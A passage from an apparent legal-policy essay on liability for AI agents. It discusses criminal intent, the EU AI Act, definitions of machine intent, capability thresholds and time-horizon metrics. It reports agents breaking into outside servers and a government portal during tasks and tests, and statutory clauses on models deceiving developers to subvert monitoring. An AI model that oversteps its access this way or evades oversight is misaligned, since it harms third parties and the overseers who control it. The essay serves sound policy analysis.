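Recklessness is harder still to find in Anthropic's case, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular realised that the machines were online. But Anthropic lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking all routes to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time. A civil court could well find those omissions careless, but it is more doubtful that they were a gross departure from reasonable care, which the Code requires for a crime.

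Suppose the developer in Case C did everything right. It checked its containment, watched the logs and stopped at every alarm, but the agent still escaped through an unknown flaw. In that case, no one had any of the four mental states, unless a court treats the agent's own goal as intent.

### The EU's intended-purpose test

The high-risk category in the EU's AI Act depends on what a system's provider intends it for, although the Act doesn't depend on criminal intent. A system can be high-risk either because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, or because its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education.

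A general agent fits this test badly because its provider may have no particular use in mind. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status by describing the agent's purpose as outside the eight areas, or whether authorities may look at what customers do with it. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would narrow this gap by making high-risk status the default for general-purpose systems. They would have less effect on an agent sold specifically for managing cloud costs, as the one in Case B might be, because cost control is not on the list.

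The Act allows for a change of purpose. If a customer adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, the customer takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider has to cooperate unless it had clearly ruled out that adaptation. But this provision is written for cases where a person changes the purpose. In Case B the purpose stayed the same, and the agent pursued it by breaking into another firm's machines.

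High-risk status might not have prevented the break-in anyway. Providers of high-risk systems must ensure appropriate accuracy, robustness and consistency. Gardhouse and colleagues think accuracy and consistency in particular suit tasks with a clear right answer, such as image recognition, and suit agents poorly. The retailer's agent did cut the bill, so it performed well by a crude measure of accuracy.

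None of these duties was in force during the incidents of 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models fit such incidents better. Developers who follow the accompanying voluntary code of practice assess the risks of loss of control and offensive hacking whatever the model is for, and test models together with the tools an agent would use.

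### Negligence, product liability and supervision

Supporters of existing law can fairly reply that civil liability doesn't require a guilty mind. A victim can sue for negligence, which requires only ordinary carelessness. Someone injured by a defective product can often recover damages from its maker, sometimes without proving carelessness. Courts also hold businesses liable for failing to supervise their workers, and could expect similar supervision of AI agents.

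This works fairly well in Case B. The firm whose machines the agent used could sue the retailer for giving the agent so much freedom, and perhaps the vendor for selling an agent prone to breaking in.

Legislators could go further and impose strict liability for whatever an agent does. Leicht reports Dean Ball's objection that strict liability could paralyse deployment because developers and users cannot predict in detail what an agent will do. The objection is weaker for Case C, where the developer decides whether to run the test and how tightly to contain it.

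Case C is a harder test of the reply. Product liability probably does not apply, because the developer has not sold or supplied the agent to anyone. Leicht thinks product regulation likewise does not cover models that a company runs only internally. A duty to supervise adds little, since the developer's staff were already supervising the agent and the dispute would be about how well they did it. That leaves negligence, which is a stronger claim than it was before July 2026, because a developer could then argue that nobody could have foreseen such an escape. After the two companies' disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the risk is "no longer hypothetical".

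A victim still has to find out whom to sue, which RubyGems did not know for months. The victim also needs a loss that a court will compensate. Courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and a government may have little to claim if an agent entered its statistics portal but took no medical records. A negligence claim also fails if the developer took reasonable care. A lawsuit settles what reasonable care required only after the damage, too late to guide the developer before it started the test.

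So existing law can usually supply a defendant in Case C, but it gives the developer few specific duties beforehand, such as containing the agent, monitoring it and promptly reporting an escape. An intent-based trigger wouldn't impose those duties, because the staff meant no harm. A use-based rule could, if it applied to any developer that tests hacking skills with safeguards turned down. It would have covered OpenAI's ExploitGym runs and probably Anthropic's tests, but not the agent that was researching medicine spending in Australia. That task was dangerous only because the agent could break into a government system and was inclined to do so when stuck. A capability-based trigger could have covered that agent too, but it would also have covered equally capable agents that would never have attempted a break-in.

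## Whether an AI system's goals can count as intent

Suppose again that the developer in Case C took every reasonable precaution and its agent still broke into an outside server. The only thing resembling a guilty mind is then the agent's own goal. Whether that goal could count as intent depends on whether the system has goals in a sense precise enough for a court, whether anyone could prove what they were, and what the finding would be used for. A court could punish the system, though it is hard to see what a fine or a prison sentence would mean for software. It could attribute the agent's goal to the company that ran it, making the company liable. Or a legislature could make the goal trigger a regulatory duty, such as reporting an incident, without convicting anyone. Someone who thinks it absurd to punish software might still want developers to report models that deceive them.

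### Direct and oblique intention

Criminal lawyers distinguish direct from oblique intention. A person directly intends a result if bringing it about is their purpose, or "conscious object" in the Model Penal Code's phrase. A person obliquely intends a side effect if they don't aim at it but know that it is virtually certain. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives the standard example of someone who puts a bomb on an airliner to collect the insurance. The bomber may regret the deaths but knows they will follow if the bomb explodes. In England that can be enough intent for murder, while the Code treats it as knowledge, one step below purpose.

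A person can directly intend a result without liking it or thinking it likely. An assassin who hits his target with a very unlikely shot still intended to hit it. Direct intention also covers the means a person uses. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. The rule on means matters most for AI agents, because their harmful steps are often means to something the user asked for.

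In cases of oblique intention, English judges tell juries that they may infer intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. Taken literally, this test would not cover a bomber whose bombs usually don't go off. In 1993 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed wording that would. Under it, a person intends a side effect if they know it would ordinarily occur if their main purpose succeeded.

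### Ashton's definitions for algorithms

Ashton rewrites these ideas so that they can apply to software. An agent directly intends a result of its action if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the action could foreseeably cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it estimated was less likely to cause the result.

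The agent also directly intends any step necessary to reach a result it intends. It obliquely intends a side effect if it directly intends something else and estimates that the side effect is almost certain to follow, either from the action alone or if the action achieves the intended result. The second condition covers a bomb that may not go off but is almost certain to cause the side effect if it does.

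These conditions don't mention consciousness, so a court that took the Code's "conscious object" literally could not use them. They require a system that can choose between actions, predict their results and prefer some results to others, which not all software can do. Ashton points out that some programs learn to play games at a superhuman level without explicitly predicting the results of their moves.

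The second half of the last condition is too broad. Ashton includes it because courts infer aims from conduct, and a man who fires a loaded gun at someone's head can hardly deny he meant to hurt them. But almost any foreseen side effect would have been less likely if the agent had done something else. A man who drives to work, knowing he might hit someone, could have stayed at home. Under a literal reading of the definition, he directly intends the accident, so the definition no longer separates purpose from recklessness. Ashton recognises part of this problem, noting that a self-driving car built to minimise every bad outcome might never leave the garage.

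### A causal definition, applied to Case B

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a narrower definition of direct intention. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. By this definition, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

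To state this formally, let π be the plan the agent followed and π′ another plan it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set Y for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{U} U_{Y_{\pi \mid W}}\Big]$$

and no smaller set would do. U stands for whatever the agent values. The left side is the value it expects from the plan it chose. The right side is the value it would expect from the other plan if the outcomes in Y were guaranteed to turn out as they do under π. W is the set of circumstances in which the guarantee applies. It has to include the actual circumstances and be as small as possible, which excludes luck. Suppose an app tries to maximise viewing time and a user falls asleep with it running. The app did not intend that viewing time, because it would have got it whatever it did.

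In a numerical version of Case B, the retailer's agent can renegotiate the company's cloud contract, which is lawful and saves 60, or take over the other firm's machines, which saves 100. The takeover also knocks the other firm's website offline, which earns the agent nothing. We assume that the agent values only the saving, and that running the workload on those machines saves 100 regardless of how the agent got access to them. The agent breaks in, so the left side is 100, while the right side depends on the guarantee.

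- With no guarantee, the lawful option is worth 60. The inequality fails, so the agent had some reason to prefer the break-in.
- If the agent were going to have the use of the machines anyway, the lawful option would be worth 100. The inequality holds, so the agent intends the access.
- If the outage were going to happen anyway, the lawful option would still be worth only 60, and the inequality fails.
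- Guaranteeing both outcomes gives 100, but access alone was enough, so the outage drops out of the smallest set.

The agent therefore intends the access and only foresees the outage. To decide whether it obliquely intends the outage, a court would also need the agent's estimate of how likely the outage was. If the agent estimated a 99% chance of an outage once the workload had moved, Ashton's definition of oblique intention would probably apply. If it estimated 30%, it was taking a risk, as a reckless person does. Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't cover oblique intention.

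The answer also depends on which alternative the court compares the break-in with. If renegotiating had also saved 100, the inequality would hold with no guarantee, so that comparison would show no intention to get access. But if the court compared the break-in with doing nothing, it would count as intentional. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer would argue about which comparison was fair.

Whether an agent intended an outcome also depends on what it believed. Ward and colleagues borrow a case from philosophy in which Louis, driving nervously to murder his uncle, runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not kill him intentionally. Similarly, a model in Anthropic's hacking tests that believed it was in a simulation did not intend to enter a real company's systems. That defence does not cover Claude Opus 4.7's actions after it recognised that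 its target was real.

### How to find out what a model was after

Courts cannot observe intention directly. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" and had to rely on what he did and said. Investigators can also rerun software and inspect its internal workings.

Ward and colleagues give a version of their definition that can be tested only by rerunning the agent. The investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. In Case B, the investigator would restore the agent to its state before the break-in and give it free use of equivalent machines. If it no longer broke in, it had originally done so to get access to the machines. In another run, the other firm's website would already be offline for an unrelated reason. If the agent still broke in, it wasn't trying to cause an outage. Ward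 and colleagues prove that this method gives the same answer as the formula if the agent always makes the best choice after such a change and switches plans only when the new plan is strictly better. They accept that it is unclear how far language models fit this description.

Rerunning an agent under changed conditions can correct a mistaken impression of its goal. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent reached the coin reliably and seemed to be pursuing it. But when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course.

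Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, a model several generations old. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take the change as evidence that GPT-4 gave the first answer to get the user to seek help.

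Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make explosives, because it stopped helping once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the extra sentence may have shifted its balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A defence lawyer could raise the same doubt about almost any rerun, because changing the situation may also change what the model understands or pursues.

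Stated reasoning is easier to obtain but harder to trust. In another of the GPT-4 trials, the researchers told the model to make a user say "banana", explained that the user would say "monkey" first, and asked it to write out its reasoning. The model wrote that it needed to get "monkey" first, and then acted accordingly. Its reasoning matched its behaviour, but the researchers had supplied the goal, so this is weak evidence about goals that nobody specified. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude proposed delivering products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, a plan that would have misled an investigator who took it literally.

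In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) report evidence from their own experiments that agents keep pursuing an objective through a series of failures and invent negotiation strategies that nobody programmed. This helps to show that a system pursues something, which is why they think it is a strain to call such behaviour mere mechanical output. But persistence doesn't show which goal the system is pursuing, since the first CoinRun agent was persistent too.

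Ashton expected that being able to look inside an algorithm would be a "huge advantage" over judging a human. However, Ward and colleagues say it is difficult to examine the causal model inside a real system, and Gervais and Nay describe the decision processes of current systems as opaque even to their designers. Of these kinds of evidence, rerunning the system connects most directly to a definition of intent, but it is also the easiest for a developer to obstruct, by failing to keep the exact model and the records of its environment.

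### Treating agents as having no intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think courts can avoid deciding whether an AI system has intent. They say current AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, and they worry that people could escape liability by using software wherever the law requires intent. They propose that the law presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, where liability would normally require purpose, knowledge or recklessness.

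In Case B, a court would treat the agent as intending both the access and the outage if both were foreseeable. It would then examine whether the vendor and the retailer had taken reasonable care. The retailer could not lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with an agent.

In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the defendant had some awareness of how threatening the messages were, partly because people unsure where the line falls may otherwise censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that this reason for considering a person's actual state of mind doesn't apply to a program, because it has no liberty to protect and doesn't hold back out of fear of a lawsuit.

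Ayres and Balkin's argument is much stronger for compensation than for punishment. People pay the damages and serve the sentences, and a user who risks conviction for a serious crime because their precautions were unreasonable may well be deterred from lawful uses of agents. Ayres and Balkin's worked examples are defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money, and they would broadly keep the ordinary defamation rules for a human who decides to publish what a model wrote.

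For a few years after 1960, English courts could apply a similar presumption to people, treating a defendant as having intended the natural consequences of an act. Ashton reports that the law changed because the rule blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. That problem matters less for software because nobody is proposing to prosecute it for murder.

Even if liability doesn't depend on an agent's goal, the goal is some evidence of how the agent tends to behave, which a capability test might miss. An agent that broke into a system because that was the easiest option will probably do so again whenever that is true, while one that caused an outage as a side effect may only need a limit on how much capacity it uses.

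### Companies and the people behind them

Supporters of recognising machine intent often point to corporations, which courts convict of crimes that require intent even though a company has no mind. Gervais and Nay use this to argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, that courts routinely infer or impute it, and that it has never simply described someone's inner state. Contract law goes furthest, because American statutes allow software to form a contract that no human has reviewed, and the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent.

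In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*. Two trading programs had made a cryptocurrency trade at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange wanted to cancel it as a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer of the software that profited had known when writing it. That made sense because the program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. This approach helps much less with an agent that learned its behaviour in training, as Ashton notes.

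The analogy with companies is also limited because a company's intent normally comes from people inside it, which Ashton acknowledges as a possible objection. In Case B, nobody at the retailer wanted the break-in or knew about it. A court could convict the retailer only by treating the agent as an employee whose goals count as the company's. A legislature could write such a rule, but it would be close to strict criminal liability. Deciding to deploy a cost-cutting agent can count as intent to accept a supplier's price, but not as intent to hack. For criminal law, Gervais and Nay propose targeted use of recklessness and of endangerment offences.

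An agent's goals can also be evidence of what humans knew. Ashton suggests that a clear definition of intent would make it harder for an owner to deny knowing what an algorithm was trying to do. Suppose the vendor in Case B had rerun its agent a hundred times before release and found that it broke in whenever that was the cheapest option. The vendor would then know that break-ins were very likely, and would look at least reckless if it sold the agent unchanged. The agent's goal seems most useful to a criminal court as this kind of evidence, which doesn't require treating the agent as a defendant.

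*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes placing legal duties directly on agents, a change it compares to the invention of corporate personhood. The law would also require people to design agents to satisfy those duties, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, so that an agent would refuse an illegal order from its own user. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". They want these duties to complement developer and user liability, and think they matter most where that liability is weak. Their main example is government, where officials often have legal immunity.

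A law-following agent in Case B would have to recognise that it had no permission to use the other firm's machines, and stay out of them. Its developer could test whether it does this before release, without deciding whether the agent has a mind. The duty would therefore take effect through the agent's design, long before any trial.

Full legal personhood is more contentious. Gervais and Nay reject the idea, raised by the European Parliament in 2017, of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". They separate an agent's legal status from the attribution of its conduct, so that a court can hold a human or company responsible for what an agent did without making the agent a person. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, which argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Rajagopalan writes that for two thousand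 years, nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders. The law could find, question, prosecute and replace those people, but an AI agent may act with no such person behind it.

Gervais and Nay say that the laws of several American states already allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If the retailer put its agent in charge of such a company and gave the company no assets, the victim in Case B could sue the company, which is a legal person, and still recover nothing.

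### "If committed by a human"

Some AI legislation already borrows from criminal law to describe what a model might do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, has such a clause. So do its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which became law, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill whose text dates from July 2026. These clauses help define the catastrophes that a developer must guard against, but they do not make the model guilty of anything.

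| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Limited oversight, intervention or supervision | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | No meaningful oversight or intervention |
| Equivalent human crime | Any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding one | Murder, assault, extortion or theft | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
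| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | As in SB 53, but excluding lost share value |

SB 1047's list of crimes was much longer. If an unsupervised agent burned down warehouses worth $2 billion and hurt nobody, its conduct could count as arson, which that bill would have covered. Arson isn't on the shorter list in the later texts, so they would cover the fire only through other language, such as their separate references to cyberattacks and to models that evade control.

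None of the three specifies what mental state the model itself must have. That is awkward, because mental states partly define these crimes. For example, taking someone's property by honest mistake is not normally theft.

On one reading, only outward conduct matters. SB 53's findings give this some support, since they mention malfunctions as well as malicious uses. But if every killing by a model counted as murder, the legislature would have had little reason to name murder, since the clause already has a threshold for deaths. Another reading would require proof of the model's own goal, perhaps by the methods of Ward and colleagues. That test would be precise but hard to use, because developers have to assess these risks before anything happens, and SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it.

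The wording fits best with a third approach, which is to imagine a person who did the same things with the same information and consider what a jury would infer about that person's intent. If an agent empties bank accounts by impersonating the customers, a person who did that would be guilty of theft, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require examining the model's internals. This approach is close to Ayres and Balkin's ascribed intention.

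Intent is hard to attribute when conduct alone doesn't settle the mental state. An unsupervised agent running a chemical plant might override a safety alarm to meet a production target, killing sixty people. Under the Model Penal Code, a human operator who did this might be guilty of manslaughter, or of murder if the recklessness showed extreme indifference to human life. The difference between the two would not have mattered under SB 1047, because either recklessness or gross negligence was enough. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, it could determine whether the clause covers the deaths. A legislature that wants to cover such accidents would do better to copy SB 1047's wording.

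SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also treat some deception by a model as a critical safety incident. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to elicit it doesn't count. Nobody has to be hurt, so SB 53 can require a developer to report an incident because of what its model was trying to do.

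The word "to" implies a purpose, and comparing the system to a human is less helpful here because a false log entry could be a lie or an error. The developer could rerun the model with monitoring switched off to help distinguish the two. If the model stops writing false entries, that suggests their purpose was to defeat the monitoring. If it continues, the entries are more likely to be errors.

SB 1047 had no equivalent clause. Its list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A developer could often check whether a user had requested the behavior by comparing the agent's log with its instructions, without any theory of the agent's goals. But the comparison can be inconclusive, as in Case B, where the employee asked for a lower bill and the agent delivered one.

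## Measuring dangerous capability and autonomy directly

Nobody can say for certain whether the employee in Case B "requested" a break-in. It is easier to establish whether the agent was able to carry one out, and its developer could have tested for that before selling it. A direct capability-based trigger depends on such a test result. For example, a legislature could require any developer whose model can break into well-defended networks unaided to secure the model and monitor its use, regardless of anyone's intent.

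### Why act before the harm

The case for such a rule starts with irreversible harms. A court can make the retailer pay for the other firm's outage, but no payment reverses an epidemic. Safin and Balta similarly distinguish agents that can only create drafts from agents that can make payments or final submissions. They point out that reversibility depends on the action, so human approval doesn't make a final step easier to undo. This premise covers a narrow set of harms. As far as anyone has disclosed, the break-ins of 2026 mostly did ordinary damage, which victims can repair by replacing stolen passwords and rebuilding servers.

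The threat of punishment also has to reach someone who will respond to it. An agent has no money or liberty to lose, and its user often doesn't have enough to lose. Suppose a user with $100,000 runs an agent that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million, but the user can lose at most $100,000, so the user's expected loss is $100. The user would have no financial reason to spend $10,000 on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would prevent $1 million in expected damage. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the user's expected loss and the expected damage. Prison might deter some users who don't fear bankruptcy, but only if the crime's definition covers their state of mind.

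Developers are easier to reach in advance because there are few of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies building frontier systems at five to ten. Each can change its models before release, and in Case C nobody else can act.

These premises support early duties for developers, but they are also consistent with an entity-based trigger. The argument for a capability-based trigger is that it matches the danger more closely. A billion-dollar spending threshold covers a large company whose models are harmless and misses a small one whose model can design pathogens. A trigger based on the dangerous ability itself avoids both errors, provided someone can measure it.

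### From a threat to a duty

Leading developers already apply capability-based triggers to themselves. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI has a similar Preparedness Framework. A statute could follow the same steps: name a threat, choose a test for it, draw out the model's best performance, compare the result with a threshold, and impose a duty if the model reaches it.

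OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had become the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model is at this level if, when given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The definition combines capability with autonomy. A legislature that copied it would still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and what makes a system well protected.

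A capability test has to represent the threat. For hacking, a developer can set up vulnerable software and check automatically whether the model breaks in. Biology is harder to test because nobody can responsibly let test subjects build a real weapon. Evaluators instead use written questions or harmless laboratory work.

Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR does this in its own tests. Staff first try the model on a small practice set of tasks, choose a suitable scaffold (a poor one makes the model look weaker than it is) and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set and check whether it had enough computing budget. They also check for cheating, which would inflate the results if undetected, and re-score suspicious runs. The process usually takes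 at least one or two weeks.

Elicitation can also cause the harm it is meant to warn about, as it did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A law that requires such tests should also require developers to contain them.

Comparing a result with a threshold can be hard, as Anthropic has found. One of its thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. At that pace, new abilities might arrive faster than anyone could test for them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

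METR then published its own estimate, also roughly a doubling, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thought Anthropic already appeared to be over the threshold.

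Anthropic agreed on 10 November, in a document for its share offering, but based its view on the models it expected to build. It had judged a day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the company's research is going and the second is about a single model.

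A court could not apply a threshold of 2 to an estimate that runs from 1.1 to 2.9 unless the statute assigned the burden of proof. If the regulator has to prove that a model crossed the threshold, a developer in Anthropic's position probably has no duty, but the duty applies if the developer has to prove that the model did not cross it. Putting the burden on the developer seems better for irreversible harms, although it will sometimes impose the duty on developers whose models are safe.

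The duty can take many forms. OpenAI's Critical level calls for stronger safeguards, and Anthropic has limited who can use some of its strongest models. Duties can also begin during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. That would help in Case C, where the danger arose before release. At the extreme, the duty could be to stop, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

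Companies can revise their voluntary frameworks at any time. Three new versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Quick revision keeps thresholds current as the technology changes, but it would also let a company move a threshold that its models were about to cross. A legislature would have more trouble keeping thresholds current, but it would have less reason to move them to accommodate a company's models.

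### Levels of autonomy and length of tasks

A regulator can't tell from a hacking score how much an agent does unsupervised. Safin and Balta pair their five-level autonomy scale with a second scale for what they call "agency", meaning what a system can perceive and affect.

| Level | Autonomy: the person's role | Agency: the system's reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who commands each sub-task | Works only from the text it receives |
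| 2 | Collaborator, who works back and forth with the agent | Uses safe local tools |
| 3 | Consultant, who confirms the agent's plan | Reads outside sources but cannot change them |
| 4 | Approver, who signs off consequential actions | Makes outside changes that are easy to reverse |
| 5 | Observer, who monitors and can intervene | Makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

They argue that people have fewer chances to correct a more autonomous agent, so there must be tighter limits on what it can affect. A legislature could turn this into a trigger by requiring human approval whenever an agent can make changes that are hard to undo. Inspectors could check compliance by reviewing the agent's permissions and approval steps, without testing its abilities.

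The weakness of these levels is that they describe an agent's design, and a capable agent may not stay within it. OpenAI's agent in the Australian Medicare case was presumably meant only to read public sources, which is level 3, but it got into a government system. Limits on permissions therefore depend on a judgement about whether the agent can get around them, so a capability test is still needed.

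People often take METR's time horizon for a measure of autonomy. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If *β* were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability would have a three-hour horizon at 80%. A statute with an eight-hour limit would cover this model or miss it depending on which reliability the drafters chose.

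METR warns that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act alone. It also doesn't imply an even chance of success on every task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model well under a legal limit could therefore be completely reliable at the task a regulator is worried about.

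The estimates are also imprecise for individual models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since labelled anything above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Time horizons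 are good evidence of how fast frontier AI is improving, but much weaker evidence of whether a particular model is above a threshold, which is what matters for a legal trigger.

METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who carried out the update, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

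### A legal ceiling on agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would regulate how strongly an agent pursues things on its own, separately from how clever it is. They also call this "agency", but they mean something closer to temperament than to tools and access, and they divide it into three parts:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences from task to task.
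- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking anyone.
- Goal persistence is how doggedly it tries new strategies when the first ones fail.

Boddy and Joseph would measure these traits from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Researchers would run the model through scenarios that bring out each trait and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read the trait from the activations. A second probe would supply a direction *v* for changing the activations. Software would then replace the activations *h* with *h* + *αv* and adjust *α* until the first probe's reading reached a chosen target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders".

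Regulators could use measurements of agency to require tests before deployment and to set stricter limits in sensitive fields, while insurers could charge more for high-agency systems. The law would prohibit further development or deployment of systems above a maximum level of agency. Boddy and Joseph compare this ceiling to emission standards but don't propose a figure.

The proposal covers persistence, which a test of hacking skill leaves out. OpenAI had trained the model that did most of the Hugging Face break-in to be highly persistent, and measuring that trait might have given a useful warning. But persistence is also much of what customers pay for. Boddy and Joseph would themselves keep it high in critical infrastructure, for reliability, while lowering the other two traits. A regulator setting a single ceiling on "agency" would have to weigh the three traits against one another.

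They have not yet tested the sliders and accept that the approach needs validation. The scale may be the hardest part to get right. They would calibrate it in standard deviations of a probe's readings, and they expect this to make settings comparable across models. But if each model's own readings set the standard deviation, a high reading for a model that gives up easily could mean less persistence than an average reading for one that rarely does. Emission limits work because a gram of soot is the same from every car. A court could not apply an agency ceiling fairly without a similar common unit.

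### Whether test results predict harm

A capability-based trigger is worthwhile only if models above the threshold really are more dangerous. The best-designed evidence comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Models of that period already did well on written biology tests, so a good written score was a poor guide to what a beginner could achieve in the laboratory with a model's help. The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless. With 153 people, it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and a trained biologist might get much more out of the same model. Models have also improved a great deal since.

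Anthropic uses two biology thresholds, a lower one for help with known types of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for novel types. In September 2026, in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. These judgements are hard to check against outcomes. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic has blocked multiple accounts that used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. This suggests that some people want such help, but it doesn't show how much difference the help would have made.

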